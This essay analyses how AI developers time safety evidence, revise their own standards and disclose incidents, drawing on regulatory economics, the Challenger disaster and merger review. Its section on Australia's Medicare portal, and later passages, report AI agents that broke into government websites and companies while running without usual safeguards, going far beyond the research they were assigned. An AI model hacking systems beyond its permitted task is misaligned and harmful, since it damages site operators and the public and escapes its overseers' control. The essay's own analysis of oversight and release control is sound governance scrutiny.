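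The developer has the same power that the chair of the release committee had when she could make a single offer that nobody could amend. It offers the regulator the least evidence she will accept. If the regulator could insist on more, and testing were free and instant, she could wait until she knew which models were safe.

### A standard set in advance

When testing costs money, a regulator who can always ask for more evidence may end up with none. Suppose each test costs the developer $4 million, approval is worth $10 million, and there is time for at most two tests. A safe model passes a test 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time.

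After one pass, the model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, which is enough for the regulator to approve it. Approving it then is worth 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to her. But if she waits and approves only after a second pass, she can expect 0.64 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.56, and the developer pays for the test. The developer would agree to the second test because, after one pass, spending another $4 million gives it a 68 per cent chance of earning $10 million.

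However, the developer can anticipate this before the first test. It has a 50 per cent chance of passing that test, so its expected result is 0.5 × ($6.8 million − $4 million) − $4 million, a loss of $2.6 million. It therefore never starts testing, and the regulator gets no test results.

If she could promise to approve after one pass, the developer would expect to gain $1 million and would run the test, and she would expect a gain of 0.2. The promise has to be binding, because once the model has passed she would prefer to break it and ask for the second test.

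In the general model, evidence arrives continuously. The applicant stops and gives up if *q* falls to a lower limit, which the applicant chooses. The regulator approves if *q* rises to an upper limit, which depends on the rules:

| Rules | Evidence needed for approval | When the applicant gives up | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant may apply only once | Least | Latest | Most | Fewest |
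| The regulator commits to a standard in advance | In between | In between | In between | In between |
| The regulator can ask for more and has made no commitment | Most | Soonest | Fewest | Most |

Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do at least as well when the regulator commits to an approval standard in advance as when she can keep asking for more evidence. She commits to a lower standard than she would later want. Setting it slightly below the level she likes best does her almost no harm, and it encourages the applicant to continue the research after some bad results, which she values because she does not pay for it.

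The single application, which gave the regulator nothing in the example with free tests, can produce the largest combined gain when research is expensive or delay causes large losses. Under the other rules, the applicant gives up too soon and the regulator ignores what the applicant loses by waiting. This is a weaker argument for letting AI developers decide when they have tested enough, because it weighs a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of harm and counts only the applicant's and regulator's gains and losses. The result does not apply if a model could harm people whose losses neither of them takes into account.

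American drug law has used each of the three sets of rules in turn. Early in the twentieth century, companies decided when to sell a drug, and doctors had to accept or refuse it on the evidence available. A 1938 law required companies to submit safety data, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. After 1962, the agency could set standards for each stage of testing before the research began.

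OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also ask for more evidence, but management does not have to wait for its opinion, so in practice management decides when there is enough evidence. A published safety framework is like a commitment to a standard, except that the company doing the tests also wrote the standard and can rewrite it.

### What the model leaves out

The regulator in the model sees every test, so the applicant cannot run five tests and report only the best one. Henry and Ottaviani note that the results would be the same if the applicant saw the evidence privately and could prove what it had found, but only if the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. A release committee lacks that information if it does not know how many attempts the developer made. An earlier draft, Henry and Ottaviani (2014), does consider applicants who withhold results.

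Henry and Ottaviani also assume that both sides start with the same opinion of the product, but a developer usually knows its model better than any reviewer does. They treat approval as final, though a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it later. A mistaken approval does less harm if the model can be withdrawn, as long as someone notices the harm in time. Henry and Ottaviani examine recalls in separate work with Marco Loseto.

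The model also leaves out reputation and competition. Its applicant loses nothing if an approved product turns out to be bad, so the model may underestimate how much testing a company with a reputation to protect would do. The applicant also has no rivals, so the model may overestimate how much testing a developer would do when racing a competitor, since the race gives it an extra reason to stop early.

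### Unwelcome news on a Friday

After testing ends, someone must decide when to disclose the results. David Gergen, an adviser to President Reagan, said in 1984 that he had learned early that if he wanted nobody to notice a piece of news, he should "put it out Friday afternoon at 4 p.m."

Gersen and O'Connell (2009), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested whether US agencies follow this advice, using rulemaking records from 1983 to 2008 for all 15 cabinet departments and 32 other agencies. If agencies ignored the day of the week, about 20 per cent of their announcements would fall on each weekday.

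| Type of announcement | Share made on a Friday |
|---|---|
| All final rules | Just under 22% |
| Significant final rules | 31.9% |
| All withdrawals of proposed rules | 29.9% |
| Significant withdrawals | 30.9% |

The first row gives little support to Gergen's rule. The other rows support it more, but a Friday peak does not show that anyone was hiding anything. Officials may simply like to finish a big piece of work before the weekend, as drug regulators seem to do before a holiday. After adjustment for political conditions and the type of rule, significant final rules were only about 3 percentage points more likely than others to come out on a Friday or weekend.

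A better test is whether agencies favour quiet times when they have more to fear from attention. For example, an agency run by a president's appointees should worry more when the other party controls Congress. Gersen and O'Connell found no link between Friday announcements of final rules and divided government, election years or the kind of agency. They also classified agencies as liberal or conservative, and found that those whose leaning differed from the president's did not favour quiet times either.

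The results for congressional recesses, when opponents find it harder to organise a political response, were mixed. Rules that affected state governments were more likely to come out during a recess. But under divided government, agencies were less likely to issue final rules during a recess, the opposite of what they would be expected to do if they were trying to hide rules. Agencies also issue slightly more rules in December, when Congress is often away, so the time of year may explain some of the apparent effect of recesses.

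Withdrawals fit the theory somewhat better. Under divided government, agencies were more likely to withdraw a proposed rule during a recess, though less likely to do so on a Friday. On 31 December 2003, for instance, the workplace safety agency withdrew proposed rules that would have required hospitals and prisons to test employees for tuberculosis, and no major newspaper reported it.

Gersen and O'Connell attribute the difference to what happens after the announcement. An agency must publish a final rule in an official register and normally wait at least 30 days before it takes effect, so interest groups can find it and sue. A withdrawal usually takes effect at once and is harder to challenge in court, so opponents depend more on journalists and legislators. In their view, an awkward date cannot hide a decision, but it can make monitoring and responding harder, which may determine which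 groups do so.

We find this explanation plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers could not measure how controversial each rule was, and they called their analysis preliminary. If agencies bury only a few decisions each year, the pattern could be too small to show up in the statistics.

Agencies can also choose when to publish a rule by holding it back after it is finished. In a sample of US rules in a Cato Institute article, agencies waited an average of just under 17 days between White House approval and publication, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waited 45.9 days. Stuart Shapiro, a former official in the office that approves rules, called the delay clearly strategic because the EPA has the most controversial rules. But the EPA's rules may also be longer and take more work to prepare for publication.

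### Safety reports that followed the model

AI developers describe a model's safety tests, their results, and the model's safeguards in a system card, which Google calls a model card. The card may be the only account of these that outsiders see.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days later. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

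Google's other explanation was that the release was preliminary. The public could nonetheless use Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout those 22 days. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes full technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. In the card, Google promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series was generally available. The company's label for a release therefore determines when outsiders learn about its safety, much as the word "variant" can determine whether a committee reviews a model.

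If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, missing results cannot explain the delay in publishing the model card, although writing and checking a report takes time. A thorough card would have made the delay easier to defend, but this one ran to six pages, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

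British lawmakers later wrote to Google that the delay was "a troubling breach of trust with governments", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In their view, Google had broken a commitment it made at an international summit. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had also published a system card late, weeks after it released Deep Research, a tool that carries out research online.

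When a model card is published on release day, businesses can use it to decide whether to adopt the model, and researchers can check the developer's claims while people are still paying attention. Three weeks later, some customers will have built products on the model, so acting on a worrying result would be harder. None of this shows that Google's card contained a result that would have changed anyone's mind, or that Google chose the date to avoid scrutiny.

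### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Anyone could see that Google's card was missing. But when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government did not know about it for nearly three months and so had no reason to ask.

OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to parliament.

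| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 4 |
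| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 4 |

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the incident. The first 54 days of the delay therefore reflect how long OpenAI took to look. Once it knew about the incident, OpenAI chose to wait another 29 days before disclosing it.

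OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

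His explanation is believable. A review of that size will turn up many events that only look like break-ins, and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Warning them about every suspicious event would waste their time. But waiting was a poor way to establish the facts in this case, because Services Australia could inspect its own server. Its staff confirmed the weakness four days after finding the email, with a weekend in between.

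OpenAI sent the email to a public address for security tips, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Outside researchers normally report weaknesses to that address, and OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide evidence, although the choice of address might look like an attempt to avoid attention. Kwon told the hearing that the company would make sure to use all the right channels in future.

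If Services Australia had been notified on 12 August, it could have begun fixing the portal four weeks sooner. The delay mattered because, according to OpenAI, the agent had not needed an account or password, so anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. The agency could also have searched its records for other intruders while those records were more recent, and warned the operators of other government websites. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents got into at least five federal and state sites.

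Earlier notice would also have reached Australia's AI Safety Institute and parliament while OpenAI was still making decisions. That August, the company had paused some of its training. Australian officials could not have ordered it to extend the pause, but they could have asked which safeguards would be in place before similar agents ran again. By October, they were asking about decisions OpenAI had already made.

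Earlier notice could not have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, so delays within the government would probably have used up some of the time gained. The government is now considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome.

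Telling the public about a breach is a separate decision from telling the website's operator. Announcing this one before Services Australia had fixed the weakness could have helped other attackers, so a short period of secrecy was reasonable. Secrecy also gave the government some control over when the news came out. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in late September. Emails showing the government's own delays became public two months later, after a senator asked for them.

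## Changing the standard before a decision and releasing before review ends

Australian officials could question OpenAI only after it had acted. Normally, someone sets a standard, and reviewers then compare the model with it before the company acts. A company breaks this order if it changes the standard when it can already see how a model will do, or if it acts before the reviewers finish.

### A limit that follows the score

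Suppose the release committee bars any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous capabilities. A new model scores 54, and the chair proposes raising the limit to 55. If the members agree, the model meets the standard, but if they raise the limit whenever a model exceeds it, the limit cannot stop a release.

The chair may still be right that the old limit was too strict. Suppose it was too strict in 20 of every 100 cases in which a model exceeds it. A careful committee raises the limit in 18 of those 20 cases and, by mistake, in 8 of the other 80, so 69 per cent of its changes are justified. A committee eager to release raises it in all 20 cases and in 48 of the other 80, so only 29 per cent are justified. Both committees can give the same reasons every time, so an outsider who sees a single change cannot tell which committee made it.

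### The cost of undoing a release

Releasing a model before review ends changes the fallback outcome, because the model then stays on sale, rather than off the market, if the committee makes no decision.

Releasing a model before review ends also increases the loss from refusing it. The reviewer in the section on deadlines counted a release as a gain of 1 and a flaw as a loss of 50, so she accepted a risk of at most 2 per cent. Suppose the company releases the model before she finishes, and each week of use adds 0.5 to the loss from withdrawing it, because customers build products on it. She now leaves the model in use if 1 − 50*r* is at least −*c*, where *r* is the risk of a flaw and *c* is the loss from withdrawal.

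| Weeks in use | Cost of withdrawal | Highest risk she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 6% |
| 8 | 4 | 10% |

After eight weeks, she would leave even an untested model in use, despite its 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, because withdrawing it would do real harm to customers. Her decision isn't careless, but the company created the potential for that harm by releasing early and now benefits from it. Eight weeks without trouble would also be some evidence that the model is sound, though not evidence against flaws that take longer to appear.

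### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it. The engineers who designed the joint did not expect hot gas to touch the rings.

Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The dates below come from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

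| Date | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened where the designers had expected it to close | Thiokol scheduled no further tests of the gap |
| January 1979 | A Marshall memo called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable" | The commission found no reply |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
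| 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring was not a reliable backup | They reclassified the joint as having no backup, and flights continued |
| July 1985 | Gas had damaged a backup ring in another joint | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it six times in a row |

The damage in 1981 was the worst ever found on a main ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster. Between 1980 and 1982, NASA classified the joint as having a backup, although the agency wrote in its own list of critical parts that nobody knew whether the backup would work late in ignition.

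The original standard was no damage, but as the damage continued, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. In practice, they came to judge each flight by what earlier flights had survived, much as a developer might compare each update only with the version before it. The safe landings were weaker evidence for the new standard than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. Even if each flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38 per cent.

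A launch constraint is supposed to stop flights until someone resolves the problem or formally waives the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, both imposed this one and waived it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior managers responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers, although Mulloy told the commission that everyone had known about the O-ring problem. It also found that the paperwork for Challenger's reviews did not mention the O-rings.

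### The evening before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature would be around 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past some of them. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

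Their evidence was incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted he could not quantify the danger and said he had been trying to get more data since October. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation at about 11 p.m., less than eleven hours before the scheduled launch.

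Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual rule. Lund agreed that "the roles kind of switched", although he did not realise it until several days later.

The reversal mattered because the evidence did not firmly support either conclusion. Suppose the engineers had put the risk of failure at 20 per cent. NASA would have to wait under a rule that allows a launch only if the risk is below 1 per cent, but could launch if the engineers had to show that failure was more likely than not. Shifting the burden of proof therefore has the same effect as changing the standard, without anyone having to rewrite a document. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noted that the engineers could not have proved that the joints would fail, since five of them held.

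### Misconduct or drift

The commission concluded that the senior managers would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. In its account, poor communication was largely to blame, and some of the silence was deliberate. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, confirmed that he had decided not to tell the managers above him about the dispute that evening, although his deputy had recommended telling them.

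The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct and expected to find it here too, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her 1996 book on the launch, she concluded instead that the people who worked on the boosters had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, decided that enough margin remained, and treated that decision as the starting point for the next one. She called this the normalization of deviance.

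The remedy depends on which reading is right. Better reporting would have stopped the launch if the commission was right, but if Vaughan was right, senior managers might have read about a constraint and an approved waiver and accepted both, as the project managers had. The commission's own finding that the project managers believed they had ample margin partly supports Vaughan. Lund's late discovery that the roles had switched also fits drift better than a plan. But drift does not explain Reinartz's silence very well. Drift probably explains why people who knew about the damage stopped worrying, while poor reporting kept the question from people who might have seen it afresh.

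### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Several important revisions of AI developers' own standards came close to a release or an assessment.

| Date | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level in advance | 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI published a clause on rivals that release risky models | 1 day before it released o3 |
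| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed its security standard | 8 days before it released Claude Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaced much of its safety framework | 14 days after it published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used numbered AI Safety Levels for increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Level 3 included protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders this standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. A revision on that date extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", including employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

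Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said the main danger at this level was that many people without much expertise could use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get such a model by defeating its safeguards than by theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The level also covered models that could automate junior research work, but there Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

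Critics thought the change could be large, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had such access. They also pointed out that outside criminals often break in through an insider's account, and that a stolen model could help a less careful developer speed up its research. Most seriously, they suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. Outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic may have met both, and may have looked closely at the wording only because it was about to apply the standard for the first time.

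According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released Opus 4 before it had finished working out whether the model needed Level 3 safeguards. As a precaution, it applied those safeguards at release and reserved the right to remove them later. If it never finished the assessment, the stricter safeguards would stay.

The March change also drew criticism from Obsolete, whose *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that in 2023 the company had promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. By May 2025, Anthropic had defined the capabilities that would require Level 4, and it checked Opus 4 against them. But as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it never clearly defined the Level 4 safeguards. A developer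 that finds its model has reached a level with undefined safeguards has to write the standard already knowing the result.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now presents many stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry and will not necessarily follow them if other companies don't.

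The rewrite also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with what had been the next one up, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

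In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company gave several reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had done less than it had hoped.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place.

It said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

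Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regarded the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the rewrite, answered this kind of criticism in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought it was binding. A commenter on his piece recalled Anthropic employees saying explicitly that the policy was a commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If Karnofsky is right about the text, the old policy was never binding in the way that makes a standard set in advance effective.

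Williams and Freund, who work at the think tank GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. One reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Strict standards create this problem when a company judges its own models, since a company that cannot loosen the standard may skew its assessment instead. Williams and Freund thought an honest change was better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep, but they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

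### Standards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI released o3 a day after publishing the framework, but because any adjustment has to be public, the timing alone does not suggest that o3 needed one.

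Anthropic had a similar clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 the clause applied if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The case for such clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The objection is that the clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and each may lower its safeguards to 1 point above the weakest rival's. If a fourth company releases a model with safeguards rated 3, the other three may all drop to 4. The clauses also reward a company for concluding that its own contribution to the danger is small. OpenAI's requirement of a public acknowledgement helps, since critics could then examine that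 conclusion.

### When a revision is learning

Some revisions made close to a decision are sensible. Anthropic once had to test its models every three months and, in 2024, finished one round three days late. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing. Relaxing a rule just after breaking it looks bad, but the explanation is consistent with the evidence on deadlines.

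A reason for changing a standard is more convincing if it would have been a good reason before anyone knew the result. Anthropic's argument about insiders meets this condition because it does not depend on Opus 4, but this also means the company could have made the change months earlier. The argument that tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold is different, because Anthropic could learn this only by approaching a threshold.

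It also matters whether a company's changes tighten or loosen its standard. If honest mistakes are as likely to make a standard too lax as too strict, a careful company should tighten its rules about as often as it loosens them. But a company that deliberately started with cautious rules would mostly loosen them as it learned. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026, and has both tightened and loosened it. In April it gave its trust more power over outside review. In July it reduced the minimum number of employees who must receive a completely unredacted Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers of its models, to 200.

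The July version also revised the research threshold again. Anthropic decided that its models would not cross the threshold if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. That may well be true, but the company is still adjusting the threshold while its models approach it.

Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so critics may not see a weaker rule until it already applies. The company could answer many suspicions by reporting whether its latest model would also have met the previous version.

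### Use inside the company

A company's staff may use a model before its safety tests are complete, so it can do harm well before a public release. Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, said in September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to recent incidents, though he did not name one.

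OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI intentionally left some off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. There is a good reason to test this way, because safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. But the test itself can then cause harm, and a rule requiring testing before use does not prevent that. The test needs its own safeguards, such as effective isolation from the internet.

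Reporting on internal use tends to come after the use has begun. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models it has already analysed publicly. If it takes 60 days to determine this, staff could use the model for 90 days before outsiders read about it. When outsiders review a Risk Report, they receive it up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the board may have to form a view without their comments. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review first.

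Internal use also makes a model harder to withdraw. Once engineers rely on it to write code, taking it away slows down everything they are working on, perhaps including the next model and the safety tests. The same can happen outside the company before a review, as with Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India.

### Staged release

A staged release is a compromise between waiting for every answer and releasing to everyone. The company gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and then decides whether to widen access. If something goes wrong, fewer people suffer and withdrawing the model is easier, so it remains realistic to refuse a wider release.

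The size of the group affects how likely the company is to see a flaw. Suppose a flaw shows up for one customer in a thousand each week. With 100 customers, the company has a 33 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in four weeks. With 1,000 customers, the chance is 98 per cent, but ten times as many people are exposed to any other flaws in the model.

Trusted businesses that preview a model may find ordinary faults, but they are unlikely to try to use it for crime, so a preview without misuse is weak evidence about what would happen after a full release. A preview also gives the companies and agencies that defend computer systems time to prepare, which may be the better reason to hold one when the main danger is a cyberattack.

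In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which suggests that the concern was cybersecurity. Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

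Under that arrangement, customers have to wait until officials approve them, so silence counts as refusal. This is the safer default if the model is dangerous, but it lets officials decide which individual businesses get access. They could favour some businesses over others, or take so long to approve one that it falls behind a competitor they have already approved. Since this was a request, OpenAI could presumably have ended the preview before the officials had finished.

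## Rules that limit agenda control

Reviewers have little protection if a company can end their review whenever it likes. Binding rules can protect them better, but each rule also takes away some of the control a body needs to reach any decisions.

### Notice, papers and the right to add an item

Advance notice lets members know what they will decide and gives them time to read the papers or consult an expert. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes the rules of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Members must receive written notice of a meeting's purpose at least eight weeks ahead if they meet in person and two days ahead if they meet remotely, except in an imminent emergency. Whoever chooses the format can cut the minimum notice from eight weeks to two days.

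A committee needs an emergency exception to its notice rule, but a chair could declare an emergency just to avoid giving notice. The rules could let an emergency meeting pause a release or a test but not approve one. Even with notice, poor meeting papers can leave members unprepared. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might delay information or hide the important parts in long documents. They advise boards to check what the company provides against other sources, including trusted employees, though part-time members may lack the time.

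Advance notice does not help when a question never reaches the agenda. The chair of the release committee kept outside testing off the agenda, so none was done. If any two members could add an item, the other members would get 8 weeks of testing. A board that can hold an urgent meeting only when the company asks for one cannot respond properly to an emergency.

Members also need to know about an issue before they can raise it. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A right to add agenda items would have helped only if someone had told them about the plan before the announcement.

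A member who expects to lose a vote could fill the agenda with new items, so it is sensible to require two or three members to sign each one. If a board of ten needs six votes to act and only six members attend, any one of them can block every decision. If the rule instead requires a majority of those present, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues point out that high thresholds could bias a board towards inaction. That makes safeguards harder to impose if the company may go ahead without the board. Their advice draws on a handful of boards, and they did not measure whether any of these rules led to better decisions.

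### Fixing the order and dividing the question

As the release committee showed, requiring a chair to publish her whole list of proposals before the first vote can restrain her or help her, depending on who the members are. Members therefore also need the right to amend the list. With that right, the engineer and the sales director could have added customer release when the chair left it off.

Members can also protect themselves from agenda control if a majority can close the meeting after any vote. But a majority in a hurry can close it before a member with doubts has explained them, so the rule should guarantee every member a turn to speak.

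Most American state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject. Congress has no such general rule, so members could try to attach the AI moratorium to a budget bill and then to a defence bill. Single-subject rules lead to disputes about what counts as one subject, since a label as broad as "AI safety" could cover both a testing rule and a research budget. A strict rule can also block beneficial trades. It would have stopped the sales director and the outsider from trading early access for publication in the version where the trade benefited the whole committee.

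A milder rule lets a majority demand separate votes. Under this rule, all three members would have removed the unwanted clause from the security budget. But the sales director and the outsider are a majority, and they would have kept their package together even when it harmed the lawyer more than it helped them. The rule therefore helps remove clauses that most members dislike, but it doesn't protect a minority.

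### Review time, planned tests and second looks

A rule can stop the review clock until the company delivers the documents reviewers need. Suppose reviewers have four weeks to test a model, but the documents arrive after two. In the example from the section on deadlines, losing those two weeks raises the risk that an approved model has a serious flaw from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent. If the clock stops, the reviewers keep their four weeks and the company's delay postpones its own release. The rule can also require reviewers to list everything missing within the first few days, so that they can't repeatedly call the file incomplete.

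A test plan written in advance specifies the tests, the number of attempts, the passing score and the errors that justify a rerun. This stops a developer from repeating a test until a dangerous model passes. Medicine provides some evidence that such plans matter. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57 per cent) found a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8 per cent) did. Other things also changed, and later treatments may have had less room to improve on existing care, but it is hard to attribute the whole drop to these differences.

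A fixed plan may fail to cover a danger nobody expected. Reviewers can still run extra tests, as long as they label them as unplanned and report all the results.

Requiring a company to publish its reasons for changing a standard is a weaker limit, because a company can nearly always find a reason. The requirement helps most when the company must publish its reasons before the change takes effect and say whether its latest model would have met the old standard. Outsiders also need a written record to examine, and the European Commission could not produce one in two of the Ombudsman's three cases.

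Cohen and colleagues found more reports of adverse effects for drugs approved in December. They propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during busy periods would get another review before the final go-ahead. If 15 of every 100 approvals fall in the busy period and each gets a four-week second review, the average delay across all 100 is 0.6 weeks, compared with four weeks if every approval got one. The calendar should trigger the second review automatically, because officials may not notice when they are rushing. Cohen and colleagues also suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly over the year. Neither proposal has been tried, and officials might rush approvals in November instead.

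### Standstill periods in merger control

During a standstill period, the party under review may not carry out the action being reviewed. Competition authorities have long used such periods for mergers because two companies are hard to separate once they have combined staff, customers and secrets.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First waiting period | 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers | 25 working days, or 35 in some cases |
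| Longer review | Usually until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied with a request for more information | Another 90 working days, extendable to 125 |
| If documents are missing | The final 30 days do not start | The Commission can stop the clock |
| If the authority does nothing | The companies may merge | The law treats the merger as approved |
| Penalty for acting early | Up to $53,088 a day (2025) | Up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover |

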